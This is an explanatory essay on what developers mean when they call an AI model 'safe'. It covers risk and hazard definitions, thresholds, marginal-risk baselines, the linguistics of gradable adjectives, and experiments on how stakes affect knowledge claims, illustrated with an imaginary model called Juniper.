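# What "safe" means in AI risk assessments, and whether thresholds can be fixed in advance

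## What does a developer claim when it calls an AI model safe?

In an AI risk report, a company that builds AI models estimates how much harm those models could do and argues that the amount is acceptable. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish these arguments about their general-purpose models, which hold conversations, write software and work through long tasks. Outside reviewers, such as non-profit evaluation groups, government institutes and commercial auditors, then check the arguments.

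Major decisions depend on whether a model is judged safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) singles out the decisions to start a large training run and to release a finished model. A bad assessment result can also lead a company to add safeguards, notify its board or a regulator, or pause. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to state the point at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable".

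Developers often conclude in risk reports that a model is safe or that its risk is low. Readers can't check whether that conclusion is true until they know what it means, and the statement alone doesn't give them enough information.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers had a working vocabulary for safety before anyone applied it to AI. The international standards organizations ISO and IEC set it down in Guide 51, which they wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. The third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This includes a hospital losing its patient records to ransomware that a criminal used an AI model to write.

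A hazard is a potential source of harm. Juniper, an imaginary model, is very good at writing software. Its skill at writing ransomware is a hazard even when nobody asks for any. Hazards can also come from how a model was built. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of a model whose designers specified its goal badly, and asks whether such a fault becomes a hazardous event only once it has caused billions of dollars in damage.

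Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose releasing Juniper raises the yearly chance of a $100 million cyberattack from 6.0% to 6.1%. The expected loss rises by 0.001 × $100 million, or $100,000 a year. If there are several possible harms, the total risk is the sum of each harm's probability times its severity. *CENTRY* (2026) likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. The same model can therefore become riskier when its operators change its data, computing resources or deployment conditions.

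ISO/IEC ask only for a "combination" of probability and severity, which need not be their product. This is useful because a regulator may well want to treat two cases differently even when the expected number of deaths is the same, such as a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certain death of one person.

Writers on AI often confuse these words, as Khlaaf complained in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The confusion matters when interpreting test results. If Juniper writes working ransomware in a test, the test establishes a hazard, but not how likely anyone is to use the ransomware or how much damage it would do.

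### Safety as freedom from harm, and as acceptable risk

In everyday speech, safety means freedom from harm. Taken strictly, that definition makes every general-purpose model unsafe, as well as ordinary objects such as stepladders. The usual alternative, which goes back to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), is that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. "There are degrees of risk, and consequently there are degrees of safety," Lowrance wrote, in a passage that EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk* reprints. ISO/IEC similarly define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

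They also advise against using "safe" where a plainer word will do, because people tend to hear it as a promise of no risk. For example, they recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A developer following this advice would replace "Juniper is safe" with something like "Juniper refused 98% of requests for ransomware in our tests".

On Lowrance's definition, calling something safe takes two steps, and different people may be entitled to take each one. Davis (1976), in the *Physics Today* editorial *Public safety*, concluded from Lowrance's book that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety, since "they can only measure or estimate risk". The public or its representatives then decide whether to accept that risk. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, draw a similar distinction using the example of a lift. The strength of its cables is a factual matter, but whether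 they ought to be a hundred or a thousand times stronger than the load requires is a value judgement. Once somebody has set the requirement, "the lift is safe" becomes a factual claim that the lift meets it.

For AI models, that last step often fails because nobody has set the requirement in a form that others can use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated developers on whether they define their risk tolerances in terms that outsiders can verify, and all of them scored below 25%. When the limit is missing or vague, a developer that calls its model safe makes the value judgement and the factual claim at once.

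"Safe" and "acceptably risky" also may not mean the same thing. The racing driver Mario Andretti, quoted in EHS Today, remembered years in which the sport lost as many as six drivers. The drivers knew the risk and accepted it, but it would be odd to say that they were safe. People accept risks partly because of the benefits, and a large enough benefit can make a very dangerous activity worthwhile. So a developer might persuade everyone that Juniper's value to medicine justifies a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster without showing that Juniper is safe.

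### Why a low estimate may not be enough

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety depends on how much people know as well as on risk. By their account, both definitions are incomplete.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a builder who designs a boat that seems unsinkable. The calculated probability of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. On those figures, the money would do more good elsewhere and the boat should sail without lifeboats. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how to adjust the calculation for that possibility. Engineers do act this way: Swedish planners of a nuclear waste store put copper canisters inside clay inside deep rock, although the whole series of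 barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probability analysis.

Möller argues in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that a strictly objective concept of safety is impossible, because every statement of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge, and that the best substitute is a concept people can agree on. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), therefore makes uncertainty an explicit part of the concept.

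The point matters especially for AI. Suppose two models each have an estimated one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of causing a disaster, but the first estimate comes from decades of accident records and the second from four experts' guesses about an ability that appeared last spring. Möller and Hansson would say the two models are not equally safe.

A reader could object to including uncertainty in the definition of "safe". Perhaps engineers add lifeboats simply because lives matter a great deal and a low probability isn't zero, in which case the ship example shows how careful people should be, not what "safe" means. Someone could also raise the estimated probability to allow for errors in the method. Hansson replies to this second objection that some dangers, such as a kind of failure nobody has thought of, can't be given a meaningful probability. That seems right about new AI models, whose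 failures regularly surprise their makers. But even a reader who keeps uncertainty out of the definition should want to know how uncertain the estimate is before relying on it.

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This definition shares its core with Lowrance's, but Habli also asks to whom the risk is unacceptable, and given what else. Habli adds that such freedom is rarely certain, so anyone who claims it should state their confidence and assumptions. That duty applies whether or not uncertainty is part of the meaning of "safe".

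### Thresholds and acceptance criteria

Deciding whether a risk is "acceptable" requires a threshold, and AI developers have mostly based theirs on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will act. For Juniper, it might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm or its probability. For example, it might require that releasing Juniper not raise the yearly chance of a $100 million cyberattack by more than half a percentage point.

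Risk thresholds are closer than capability thresholds to what people care about. A capability does no damage if nobody with bad intentions can reach the model, or if defenders have already fixed the vulnerabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds gave more thought to whether large-scale harm was possible than to how likely it was, which can make the thresholds too strict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when they are no longer tied to concrete accident scenarios.

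Developers can test a model's abilities, but estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which a company first sets a risk threshold, then works out which abilities would breach it, and bases its everyday decisions on those abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a similar approach to misuse, starting from expected harm. For biological risks, it still lacks a key input, experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

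An acceptance criterion is the full rule for judging whether a result is acceptable. It specifies what to measure, where the limit lies and what proof is required. Juniper's might read: "The added yearly chance of a $100 million cyberattack stays below half a percentage point, even on the highest estimate from a panel that an outside reviewer has chosen." *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a sensible test for such rules: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. Koessler and colleagues give "Only proceed if risk is deemed low" as an example of a threshold without numbers, and it would probably fail this test.

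### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that people face. Marginal risk is what a model adds to some baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes as its baseline a world in which nobody uses language models. If the yearly chance of the big cyberattack is 4% in that world and 6% with today's models in use, then the absolute figure is 6% and the models' marginal contribution is two percentage points. (The method doesn't carry over neatly to a model that escapes human control, since without the model there is nothing to compare.)

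Arguments start with the choice of baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. If such a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, its added risk is minimal. That is reasonable, since withholding the model would protect hardly anyone. But a comparison on release day can miss the risk that arises later, when users retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

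Ziosi and colleagues list four baselines in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They also report a concern about baselines that move. If each new model is allowed to add up to half a percentage point to the risk from earlier models, and each adds 0.4 points, then ten releases raise the yearly chance of the cyberattack from 4% to 8% without any company breaking its rule.

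### What "this model is safe" leaves open

A developer that says "Juniper is safe" leaves at least six things unspecified: for whom it is safe, from which harm, in which deployment, compared with what, with what probability and on what evidence.

"For whom" matters because the people who gain from a model and the people it endangers may be different. Andretti accepted the risk of racing, but a patient in a hospital that ransomware shuts down had no choice about the risk. "From which harm" is unsettled even for bridges. Hansson notes that engineers are responsible if a bridge collapses but traditionally not if someone jumps from it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how "safety" in AI expanded from injury and property damage to include human extinction, social injustice and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Kaas and Habli would class deliberate,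 malicious harm as a security issue, so people can disagree over whether a terrorist's use of Juniper bears on its safety.

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without stated operating conditions, because it has too many possible uses. Car makers describe the conditions a self-driving system is designed for, and Khlaaf wants AI developers to do the same.

Here are two ways to fill the gaps for Juniper, with invented figures. The yearly chance of a $100 million cyberattack is 4% in a world without language models and 6% with rivals' models available. That chance rises to 6.1% if the developer offers Juniper as a monitored service, and to 6.4% if the developer publishes the weights.

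| What the sentence leaves open | Filled so that it is true | Filled so that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | The general public | The general public |
| From which harm? | A $100 million cyberattack | A $100 million cyberattack |
| In which deployment? | A monitored service | Published weights |
| Compared with what? | Today's world, with rivals' models | A world without language models |
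| To what probability? | At most 0.5 points added a year | At most 0.5 points added a year |
| On what evidence? | The experts' middle estimate | The experts' highest estimate |
| Result | 0.1 points added: safe | At least 2.4 points added: not safe |

A single change to the true version can flip the answer. If the developer publishes the weights, Juniper adds 0.4 points, which still passes. But if the developer keeps the monitored service and the baseline becomes a world without language models, the figure rises to 2.1 points, which fails. Even with the service and baseline unchanged, the answer can depend on which expert estimate is used. If the estimates for the monitored service range from 0.02 to 0.9 points, the middle estimate of 0.1 passes and the highest fails.

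Juniper's developer could fairly object to the change of baseline, since its rivals account for 2.0 of those 2.1 points. A critic could reply that every rival can make the same objection, and then no developer would take responsibility for the 2.0 points.

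## Does the word "safe" change its meaning with context?

The meaning of "safe" might fill some of the gaps in "Juniper is safe" without the developer specifying anything. If "safe" means "free of all danger", the developer is claiming that the probability of harm is zero. If it works more like "tall", somebody has to supply a limit. Linguists and philosophers have argued about this difference since the 1970s, mostly with examples about towels, jars and rods, and much of what they found also applies to "safe".

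### Scales, degrees and standards

"Tall", "expensive" and "safe" are gradable adjectives, which means they describe properties that things can have to a greater or lesser degree. The easiest way to spot a gradable adjective is to check whether its comparative makes sense. One road can be flatter than another, but it makes no sense to call one species more extinct than another.

Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, analyse these adjectives using scales, degrees and standards. A scale is an ordered set of measurements along some dimension, such as height or cost. A degree is one thing's place on that scale. The standard of application is the degree that the thing must reach before the plain adjective is true of it. For "tall", the rule is roughly:

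x is tall in context c if and only if height(x) > s(c)

Here s(c) is the standard in that context. It usually comes from a comparison class, the group of things the speakers have in mind. Kennedy and McNally's example is NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, which cost little by the standards of space missions. In a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes, the same mission at the same cost was very expensive, because the standard was different.

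Adjectives like these are called relative. An absolute adjective has its standard at one end of the scale, whatever the speakers are comparing. A rod is bent if it has any bend, and straight only if it has none. Whether an adjective is relative or absolute depends largely on its scale. Height has no maximum, so "tall" can't mean "as tall as possible". When a scale has an end, Kennedy and McNally think the standard is there by default, though they allow exceptions.

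One end of the scale of danger is no danger. Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, group "safe" and "dangerous" with "clean" and "dirty" and with "healthy" and "sick". In each pair, one word describes the lack of something and the other its presence. On their theory, a thing is safe if and only if its danger is no greater than the "zero degree of danger" in the given context. The standard for "dangerous" can be anywhere on the scale.

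### Is "safe" really at the end of its scale?

Linguists test such theories by asking which phrases sound natural. Kennedy and McNally point out that "the treatment is completely safe" sounds natural but "the treatment is completely dangerous" doesn't. "Completely" refers to the maximum of a scale, so it only works with scales that have one. Safety has a maximum, where no danger remains, but danger can always get worse.

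Rotstein and Winter find "slightly dangerous" natural and "slightly safe" odd, just as a jar can be slightly cracked but not slightly whole. If a thing becomes safe only at the very end of the scale, there are no further degrees of safety beyond that point, so it can't be slightly safe.

Calling a road safe except for some very dangerous curves doesn't deny that the road is dangerous, but calling it dangerous except for a safe stretch at the end does deny that it is safe. Phrases with "except for" usually go with claims about everything in a group, as in "everyone came except Bill". So calling something safe seems to be a claim about every part of it, while one bad part can be enough to call it dangerous. If a developer calls Juniper safe after testing only its skill at cyberattacks, most of that claim is unsupported.

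The comparative is less conclusive. Kennedy and McNally observe that if the floor is drier than the countertop, the countertop isn't dry, because nothing can be drier than a completely dry thing. But a rod can be long even if another rod is longer. If "safe" behaves like "dry", then "Juniper is safer than our last model" implies that the last model wasn't safe.

Few people would hear a contradiction in "Both ladders are safe, but the wooden one is safer." Rotstein and Winter note that one clean towel can likewise be cleaner than another, and conclude that a towel can keep getting cleaner after it counts as free of dirt. Later in the paper they loosen the theory further and tie only "completely closed" to the end of the scale, so that a door can be closed without being completely closed. On that version, a ladder could be safe without being completely safe.

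Kennedy and McNally argue that comparison classes make no difference to absolute adjectives, and they use this to explain where "very" can appear. By their reasoning, the common phrase "very safe" suggests that "safe" has a relative use as well as an absolute one.

Part of the trouble may be that safety has several dimensions. In *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, Sassoon warns that anyone applying the standard tests must watch for multiple interpretations. A ladder can be safe from tipping over but unsafe near power lines, so a speaker comparing two safe ladders may have switched from one danger to another. The tests give good evidence that safety has a maximum, and weaker evidence that a thing must reach it to count as safe.

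### "Not dangerous" says less than "safe"

Developers often report that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. Whether that makes the model safe depends partly on which levels of risk "safe" and "dangerous" each cover.

With some pairs of absolute adjectives, denying one word asserts the other, so a door that isn't open is closed. Kennedy and McNally put "wet" and "dry" in this group, but Rotstein and Winter disagree, because a moist towel may be neither. They also describe a road so bumpy that it is "certainly not safe", though a careful driver could cope with it, and they call it "almost dangerous". "Safe" is therefore a stronger claim than "not dangerous", because something can be neither safe nor dangerous.

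Juniper with published weights may be like the bumpy road. If its developer uses "dangerous" only for models that exceed the half-point limit on added cyberattack risk, Juniper isn't dangerous, but it still poses some danger because it adds 0.4 points. A critic who shows that Juniper isn't safe hasn't necessarily shown that it is dangerous.

Readers can easily miss this gap. Rotstein and Winter suggest that people treat such pairs as exact opposites unless the context tells them otherwise. "John is not sick; therefore, he is healthy" sounds reasonable, while "John is not tall; therefore, he is short" doesn't. A reader who sees only the headline "Juniper not dangerous" will probably conclude that it is safe. The developer can prevent this by saying where its standard for "dangerous" lies.

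### Why people call risky things safe

People often call stepladders and aeroplanes safe, and nobody accuses them of lying. Yet if "safe" strictly means "with no danger at all", hardly anything is safe. There are at least three explanations for why people accept this everyday use of the word.

The philosopher Peter Unger accepted the strict meaning and its consequences. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) retells an argument from Unger's 1975 book *Ignorance*. Suppose you say that the pavement is flat, and Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter. Unger argues that nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, so the pavement was never flat. If you then say that the desk is flat, he will find something flatter still. The same argument works for "safe" if nothing can be safer than a safe thing. Whichever ladder you call safe, someone can find a safer one that is lower and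 has a wider base.

On Unger's view, "the pavement is flat" is false but useful. Such loose talk is common outside safety too. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* (Lauer) gives the example of a speaker who says that five hundred people came to a rally when 489 did. *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn 1999) gives a formal account, in which a word has a strict meaning and a "halo" of other meanings that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the context. "The theater is empty tonight" is strictly false if six people came, but in a large theater it may be close enough. Similarly, the halo of "safe" would include small risks as well as zero risk.

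Lauer complains that Lasersohn did not discuss the pragmatics of loose talk. Readers of a risk report need that part most, because they want to know how far above zero the risk could be while the developer still felt free to say "safe".

Lewis agreed with Unger that nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, but thought that Unger was changing the standards halfway through the conversation. For Lewis, whether a sentence is "true enough" depends on the standard of precision in force. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes and not for others. People can change the standard just by speaking as though it had already changed. If you say that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, a low standard now applies, and you can call France hexagonal too. When Unger calls the desk flatter than the pavement, the standard rises and tiny bumps start to matter. Your earlier remark that the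 pavement is flat was still true enough when you made it.

Lewis also noticed that standards go up more easily than they come down. Someone who points out a tiny bump seems to have won the argument, even when the bump is irrelevant to what the others were discussing. Lewis saw no reason to defer to the higher standard: "It is no fault in a context that we can move out of it."

Lewis's account fits many arguments about AI. A developer calls Juniper safe, an outside reviewer mentions a far-fetched way to misuse it, and the developer then seems to have exaggerated. On Lewis's account, that impression alone isn't evidence of whose standard is better. The account doesn't support the developer either, because a low standard takes hold only if nobody objects, and readers of a published report can't object while the developer is writing it.

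The third explanation is that the word's strict meaning already depends on context, so "this ladder is safe" can be literally true. Rotstein and Winter's phrase "in the given context" allows for this. Someone who wants cloth to wear will call it clean if it has no visible spots, but a nurse who needs a bandage will call it clean only if it is sterile. Both mean that the cloth has no dirt on it, but they count different things as dirt. Similarly, people might always mean "no danger" by "safe" while counting different things as dangers.

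Liao, McNally and Meskin (2016), in *Aesthetic adjectives lack uniform behavior*, argue that linguists have often confused an adjective's sensitivity to a comparison class with its dependence on context. "Safe" could depend on context without being sensitive to a comparison class. A motorcycle wouldn't become safe just because all the others were worse, but it might be safe to sit on in a showroom and unsafe to ride on ice.

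One way to choose between the explanations is to state the strict truth after the loose version and see whether the two sound contradictory. "Mary arrived at three, but she didn't arrive until 3:02" sounds like a contradiction. "This ladder is safe, though of course people occasionally fall off" doesn't, which suggests that the speaker wasn't saying something false. The evidence isn't decisive, because Kennedy and McNally are willing to treat "the gas tank is full, but you can still top it off" as loose talk, even though they found that most speakers accept it.

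Still, "safe" seems best understood as meaning zero risk, with context determining how small a risk must be to count as zero. This also explains why Mario Andretti's fellow racing drivers were not safe, because accepting the danger didn't make it small enough to count as zero.

### Experiments with jars, rods and sculptures

In *Meaning and Context in Children's Understanding of Gradable Adjectives*, Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2009) tested whether people treat the two kinds of adjective differently. In their first experiment, thirty children aged three to five saw two objects at a time while a puppet made requests such as "Please give me the long one". Twenty-four adults did the same task with an experimenter in place of the puppet. "The long one" implies that exactly one of the objects is long. If the objects are two short rods, people can still make sense of the request by lowering the standard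 for "long" until only the longer rod meets it. All the children and 96% of the adults did so and handed over the longer rod.

Adults and children were much less flexible about "spotted". When both disks had spots, 96% of the adults refused to pick out "the spotted one", as did 70% to 90% of the children, depending on their age. One child protested, "They're ALL spotted!" When two jars were both partly filled, 88% of the adults refused to hand over "the full one".

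The children complied more often with the jars, and 60% to 70% of each age group gave the puppet the fuller one. Two findings suggest that they had not lowered their standard for "full". Eighteen of the children had judged similar jars in an earlier experiment, and none had called a jar like this one full, but eleven of them now handed it over. In the first two experiments, the children also hesitated, taking about 1.2 seconds on average between looking at the jar and touching it, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for a jar that was full or for the bigger of two blocks. Syrett and colleagues conclude that people shift the standard for "big" automatically, whereas accepting a jar that isn't full takes the extra step of deciding that it is close enough.

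This is good evidence for loose talk about "full". It is weaker evidence about risks close to zero, because the jar was noticeably short of full. Syrett and colleagues suspect that adults would have handed over a nearly full jar, and most things that people call safe are more like that jar, since their risk is close to zero.

Liao and Meskin (2017), in *Aesthetic Adjectives*, turned the task into an online questionnaire and added words that express a value judgement. In their first study, they asked forty participants in the United States to pick out one of two pictured objects or explain why they couldn't.

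| Request | Share who picked one object |
|---|---|
| The long one | 97.4% |
| The beautiful one (of two men's faces) | 43.6% |
| The straight one (neither was straight) | 17.9% |
| The spotted one (both were spotted) | 10.3% |

"Beautiful" fell between the two kinds of adjective. Three more studies, using pictures of faces, sports cars, sunflowers and abstract sculptures, found the same for "ugly" and "elegant". Liao and Meskin found that people who refused to choose between the two sculptures didn't consider them equally beautiful or elegant, since they rated them about 10 to 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. People who did choose didn't seem to be applying a minimum standard of their own that only one sculpture met, since they still gave the other 21 to 31 points on average.

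Liao and Meskin think this means supporters of the relative/absolute division must either revise it or reject the method and lose a key piece of evidence for the division.

Neither team tested "safe", and the result is hard to predict. Like "full", "safe" has a scale with an endpoint. But calling something safe may partly mean judging its risks acceptable, which would also make the word like "beautiful".

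An inexpensive experiment could test whether the meaning of "safe" changes with context. Researchers could label three ladders with yearly injury risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, show people two at a time, and ask for "the safe one". People who take "safe" to mean no danger at all should refuse every time. People who compare the two ladders should always choose the less risky one. People with a fixed limit of, say, 1 in 500 should choose the middle ladder over the riskiest one, but say that both are safe when the middle ladder is shown with the least risky one.

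### One risk in three settings

Suppose a program called Juniper has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of wiping a hospital's patient records, and an older program has a 1-in-500 chance. A buyer choosing between the two for one hospital says, "Juniper is the safe one."

After the purchase, a ward manager asks the computer department whether staff can rely on Juniper. Power cuts make the records unavailable about once every twenty years, so nobody worries about a 1 in 10,000 risk. The department replies, "Yes, it's safe."

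Meanwhile, a national regulator deciding whether 5,000 hospitals may use Juniper says, "Juniper isn't safe." The risk in each hospital is the same 1 in 10,000 a year, but across all of them the regulator should expect 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 wiped systems a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (0.9999)^5,000, or about 39%.

| Who is speaking | If "safe" strictly means no danger | If standards of precision shift | If context decides what counts as danger |
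|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer: "Juniper is the safe one" | False, but close enough | True enough | True if the buyer can ignore 1 in 10,000 |
| Computer department: "It's safe" | False, but close enough | True enough | True |
| Regulator: "It isn't safe" | True | True | True |

If "safe" were purely relative, like "long", the buyer's judgment of Juniper would depend on the product it was compared with. Juniper would stop being the safe one next to a program with a one-in-a-million risk, although nothing about Juniper had changed. The regulator has more to lose by being wrong, which may be a separate reason to ask for stronger evidence.

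The explanations disagree about whether the computer department made a mistake. If "safe" strictly means no danger, the regulator can tell the department that Juniper was never safe, even though nobody challenged the staff when they said it was. On the other two explanations, the department and the regulator can both be right, because they apply different standards.

A developer's report may reach all of these people. If the developer writes only that Juniper is safe, the ward manager and the regulator will each interpret the word by their own standards. Stating the risk as "a 1-in-10,000 chance per hospital per year of wiping the records" gives both of them the same information, and the regulator can multiply that figure by 5,000.

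## Should calling something safe need more evidence when more is at stake?

In the hospital example, the regulator could have two reasons for refusing to call Juniper safe. It might think that one wiped records system every two years, on average, is more than a country should accept, and so too much risk for the word "safe" to allow. Or it might accept that much risk but not be sure that the failure rate in each hospital really is 1 in 10,000, and need stronger evidence before using the word because a mistake would affect 5,000 hospitals instead of one.

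### A lower limit or better proof?

Suppose Juniper's developer accepts up to 0.5 percentage points of added yearly risk of a $100 million cyberattack, and then learns that such an attack would cost $1 billion. The developer could change the standard of application by lowering the limit to 0.05 points, which would keep the expected loss at the limit at $500,000 a year. Juniper would then have to be less risky to count as safe. The developer could instead change the evidential standard by keeping the limit and demanding stronger evidence that Juniper stays below it.

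The difference shows up when the evidence is very good. If everybody became certain that Juniper adds 0.3 points, it would pass the old limit however strict the evidential standard, but more tests wouldn't help it pass the new one.

A developer that does both may count the same loss twice. With the limit at 0.05 points, a model that adds twice the permitted risk costs an extra $500,000 a year in expectation. That is exactly what a model at twice the old limit cost when attacks were ten times cheaper. The mistake is no worse than before, so it gives no new reason to ask for stronger evidence. (Someone who thinks that one huge loss is worse than ten smaller ones with the same total would disagree.)

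Stakes depend on what someone plans to do as well as on what they believe. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) adopts a definition from the philosophers Anderson and Hawthorne, in which the stakes are the gap between how well an action turns out if a claim is true and how well it turns out if the claim is false. Suppose you leave home believing that the stove is off, and you are wrong. If you are out for five minutes, you come back to a bad smell and a headache, but if you are away for a week, your flat may explode, even though your belief and the evidence for it are the same in both cases.

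### The bank cases

Philosophers have mostly studied this question through the word "know". Their debate matters for risk reports because a developer that says flatly "Juniper is safe" gives the impression of knowing it.

In two stories that the philosopher Keith DeRose published in 1992, a man and his wife stop at their bank on a Friday afternoon and find long queues. The man remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the first story, little depends on when they deposit their money, and he says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the second, an important cheque will bounce if they don't deposit the money in time, and his wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. Now he says he doesn't know and had better go in and check. Many philosophers find both remarks correct, although he relies on the same memory each time.

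The same thing could happen before a model release. Suppose an engineer tested Juniper's ransomware filter two weeks ago, and it worked. This afternoon the company wants a dozen of its accountants to try the model. A colleague remarks that updates sometimes break filters, and the engineer replies, "I know it works. I tested it two weeks ago." That seems reasonable. But if the company were about to open Juniper to ten million customers, it would seem more reasonable for the engineer, with the same evidence, to say, "I don't know. I'd better test it again."

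DeRose and other contextualists explain this by saying that the meaning of "know" shifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* describes the typical version, in which the standard for knowledge gets stricter as the speaker's stakes rise or as doubts become more serious. Both of the engineer's statements can then be true, much as a person can be tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player.

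Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend an interest-relative view, on which "know" keeps one meaning but whether a person knows something depends partly on what that person stands to lose by being wrong. Stanley writes in *Precis Of Knowledge And Practical Interests* (2007) that we often feel that someone in a risky situation must be in "a particularly good epistemic position" to know. On this view, the engineer actually knows less before the public launch.

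Other philosophers hold that neither the meaning of "know" nor the standard for knowing changes with the stakes. Some think that worry makes the engineer less confident, and that people who aren't confident don't know. Others think that she knows in both cases but shouldn't say so before a public launch, because "I know it works" would suggest that nobody needs to test the filter again. That explains why she might keep quiet, but it is less clear why she would say "I don't know", which is false on this view.

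Contextualism and the interest-relative view disagree when the speaker and the person spoken about have different things at stake. Suppose an outside reviewer advising on the public launch says of the engineer who tested the filter for the accountants, "She doesn't know that it works." A contextualist can count that as true, because the reviewer's stakes set the standard. On the interest-relative view, the standard depends on the engineer's own stakes, which are low, so the reviewer may be wrong. McKenna argues that a contextualism built around practical interests handles such cases better than Stanley's interest-relative view does.

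On the interest-relative view, knowledge also seems to come and go too easily, a difficulty that *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides* (2015) calls the "stability problem". If the managers decide to launch Juniper publicly, the engineer may stop knowing that the filter works, even though she has forgotten nothing and the filter has not changed.

### Do people's judgements change with the stakes?

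All these theories are meant to explain how people ordinarily talk, so experimenters have tested them against how people actually talk. The results depend heavily on the question participants are asked.

*Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of the bank cases. The researchers gave 4,504 people in sixteen countries one of two stories about a man called Bob, with translations into fourteen languages. In both stories Bob says, "I know the bank will be open." The researchers excluded everyone who misread how much was at stake, which left 3,530 people. Bob's statement was judged true by 85% of those who read the low-stakes story and 82% of those who read the high-stakes story.

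Those people may only have been taking Bob's point of view, so Rose and colleagues also asked whether Bob knows or only thinks he knows. Fewer people said that he knows, but the gap was still small (63% versus 58%). On the original question, only the samples from Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan showed a statistically significant effect, and it was small in all three.

Francis and colleagues looked for an effect across a wider range of stakes. In one of their six scenarios, a researcher, Elaine, makes a vaccine by following a checklist. The consequences of a mistake range from one volunteer getting mild cold symptoms to a hundred volunteers dying after days of excruciating pain. The team asked 120 people how far they agreed that Elaine knows she is making the vaccine correctly. Their answers showed no effect of stakes.

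These results count against the claim that ordinary speakers readily stop saying someone "knows" something when a mistake would have serious consequences. But the experimenters told readers that Bob was right that the bank would be open, and that Elaine was right that she was following every step correctly. They had a good reason to do so, since nobody can know something false. But this may also have reassured readers, and nobody can give the reader of a risk report the same reassurance.

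Other experiments have measured how much checking people think is needed. Ángel Pinillos (2012) told people about Peter, a student about to hand in an English paper, and asked how many times Peter "has to" proofread it before he knows it is free of typos. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal. Pinillos and Shawn Simpson found a similar effect when a mistake would mean a hijacked plane rather than a missed seat in first class, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Advances in Experimental Epistemology* reports.

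Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer, in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015), doubted that this effect had anything to do with knowledge. It remained when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". A person can hope that a paper has no typos without proofreading it five times, so people were probably answering a question about how often Peter ought to proofread. Buckwalter and Schaffer attribute this to the words "has to" in the question.

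Francis and colleagues have a partial answer. They reversed the question, asking how many times someone could check and still not know, which doesn't contain the words "has to". With this wording, many more people said that the person could never know, and in some scenarios they said so more often when the stakes were higher.

The contrast between the two kinds of question holds across cultures. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* covers 17 populations in 11 countries and found a stakes effect when participants were asked how much evidence a person needs, but not when the evidence was fixed.

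### Taking it back

Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, used a method closer to what happens when somebody challenges a risk report. They asked people to imagine saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then getting a phone call. For one group, the call was about something irrelevant. A second group heard from their partner that it would be a disaster if the bank were closed. A third learned of a sign suggesting that the bank no longer opened on Saturdays. Everyone then said whether they stood by the claim. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated the experiment and added a version in which the claim was about a colleague, Peter: "Oh, so you know the bank will be open tomorrow."

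| Experiment | Took the claim back after an irrelevant call | After the stakes rose | After contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou, bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Dinges and Zakkou, typos | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov, own knowledge | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, Peter's knowledge | 11% | 61% | 94% |
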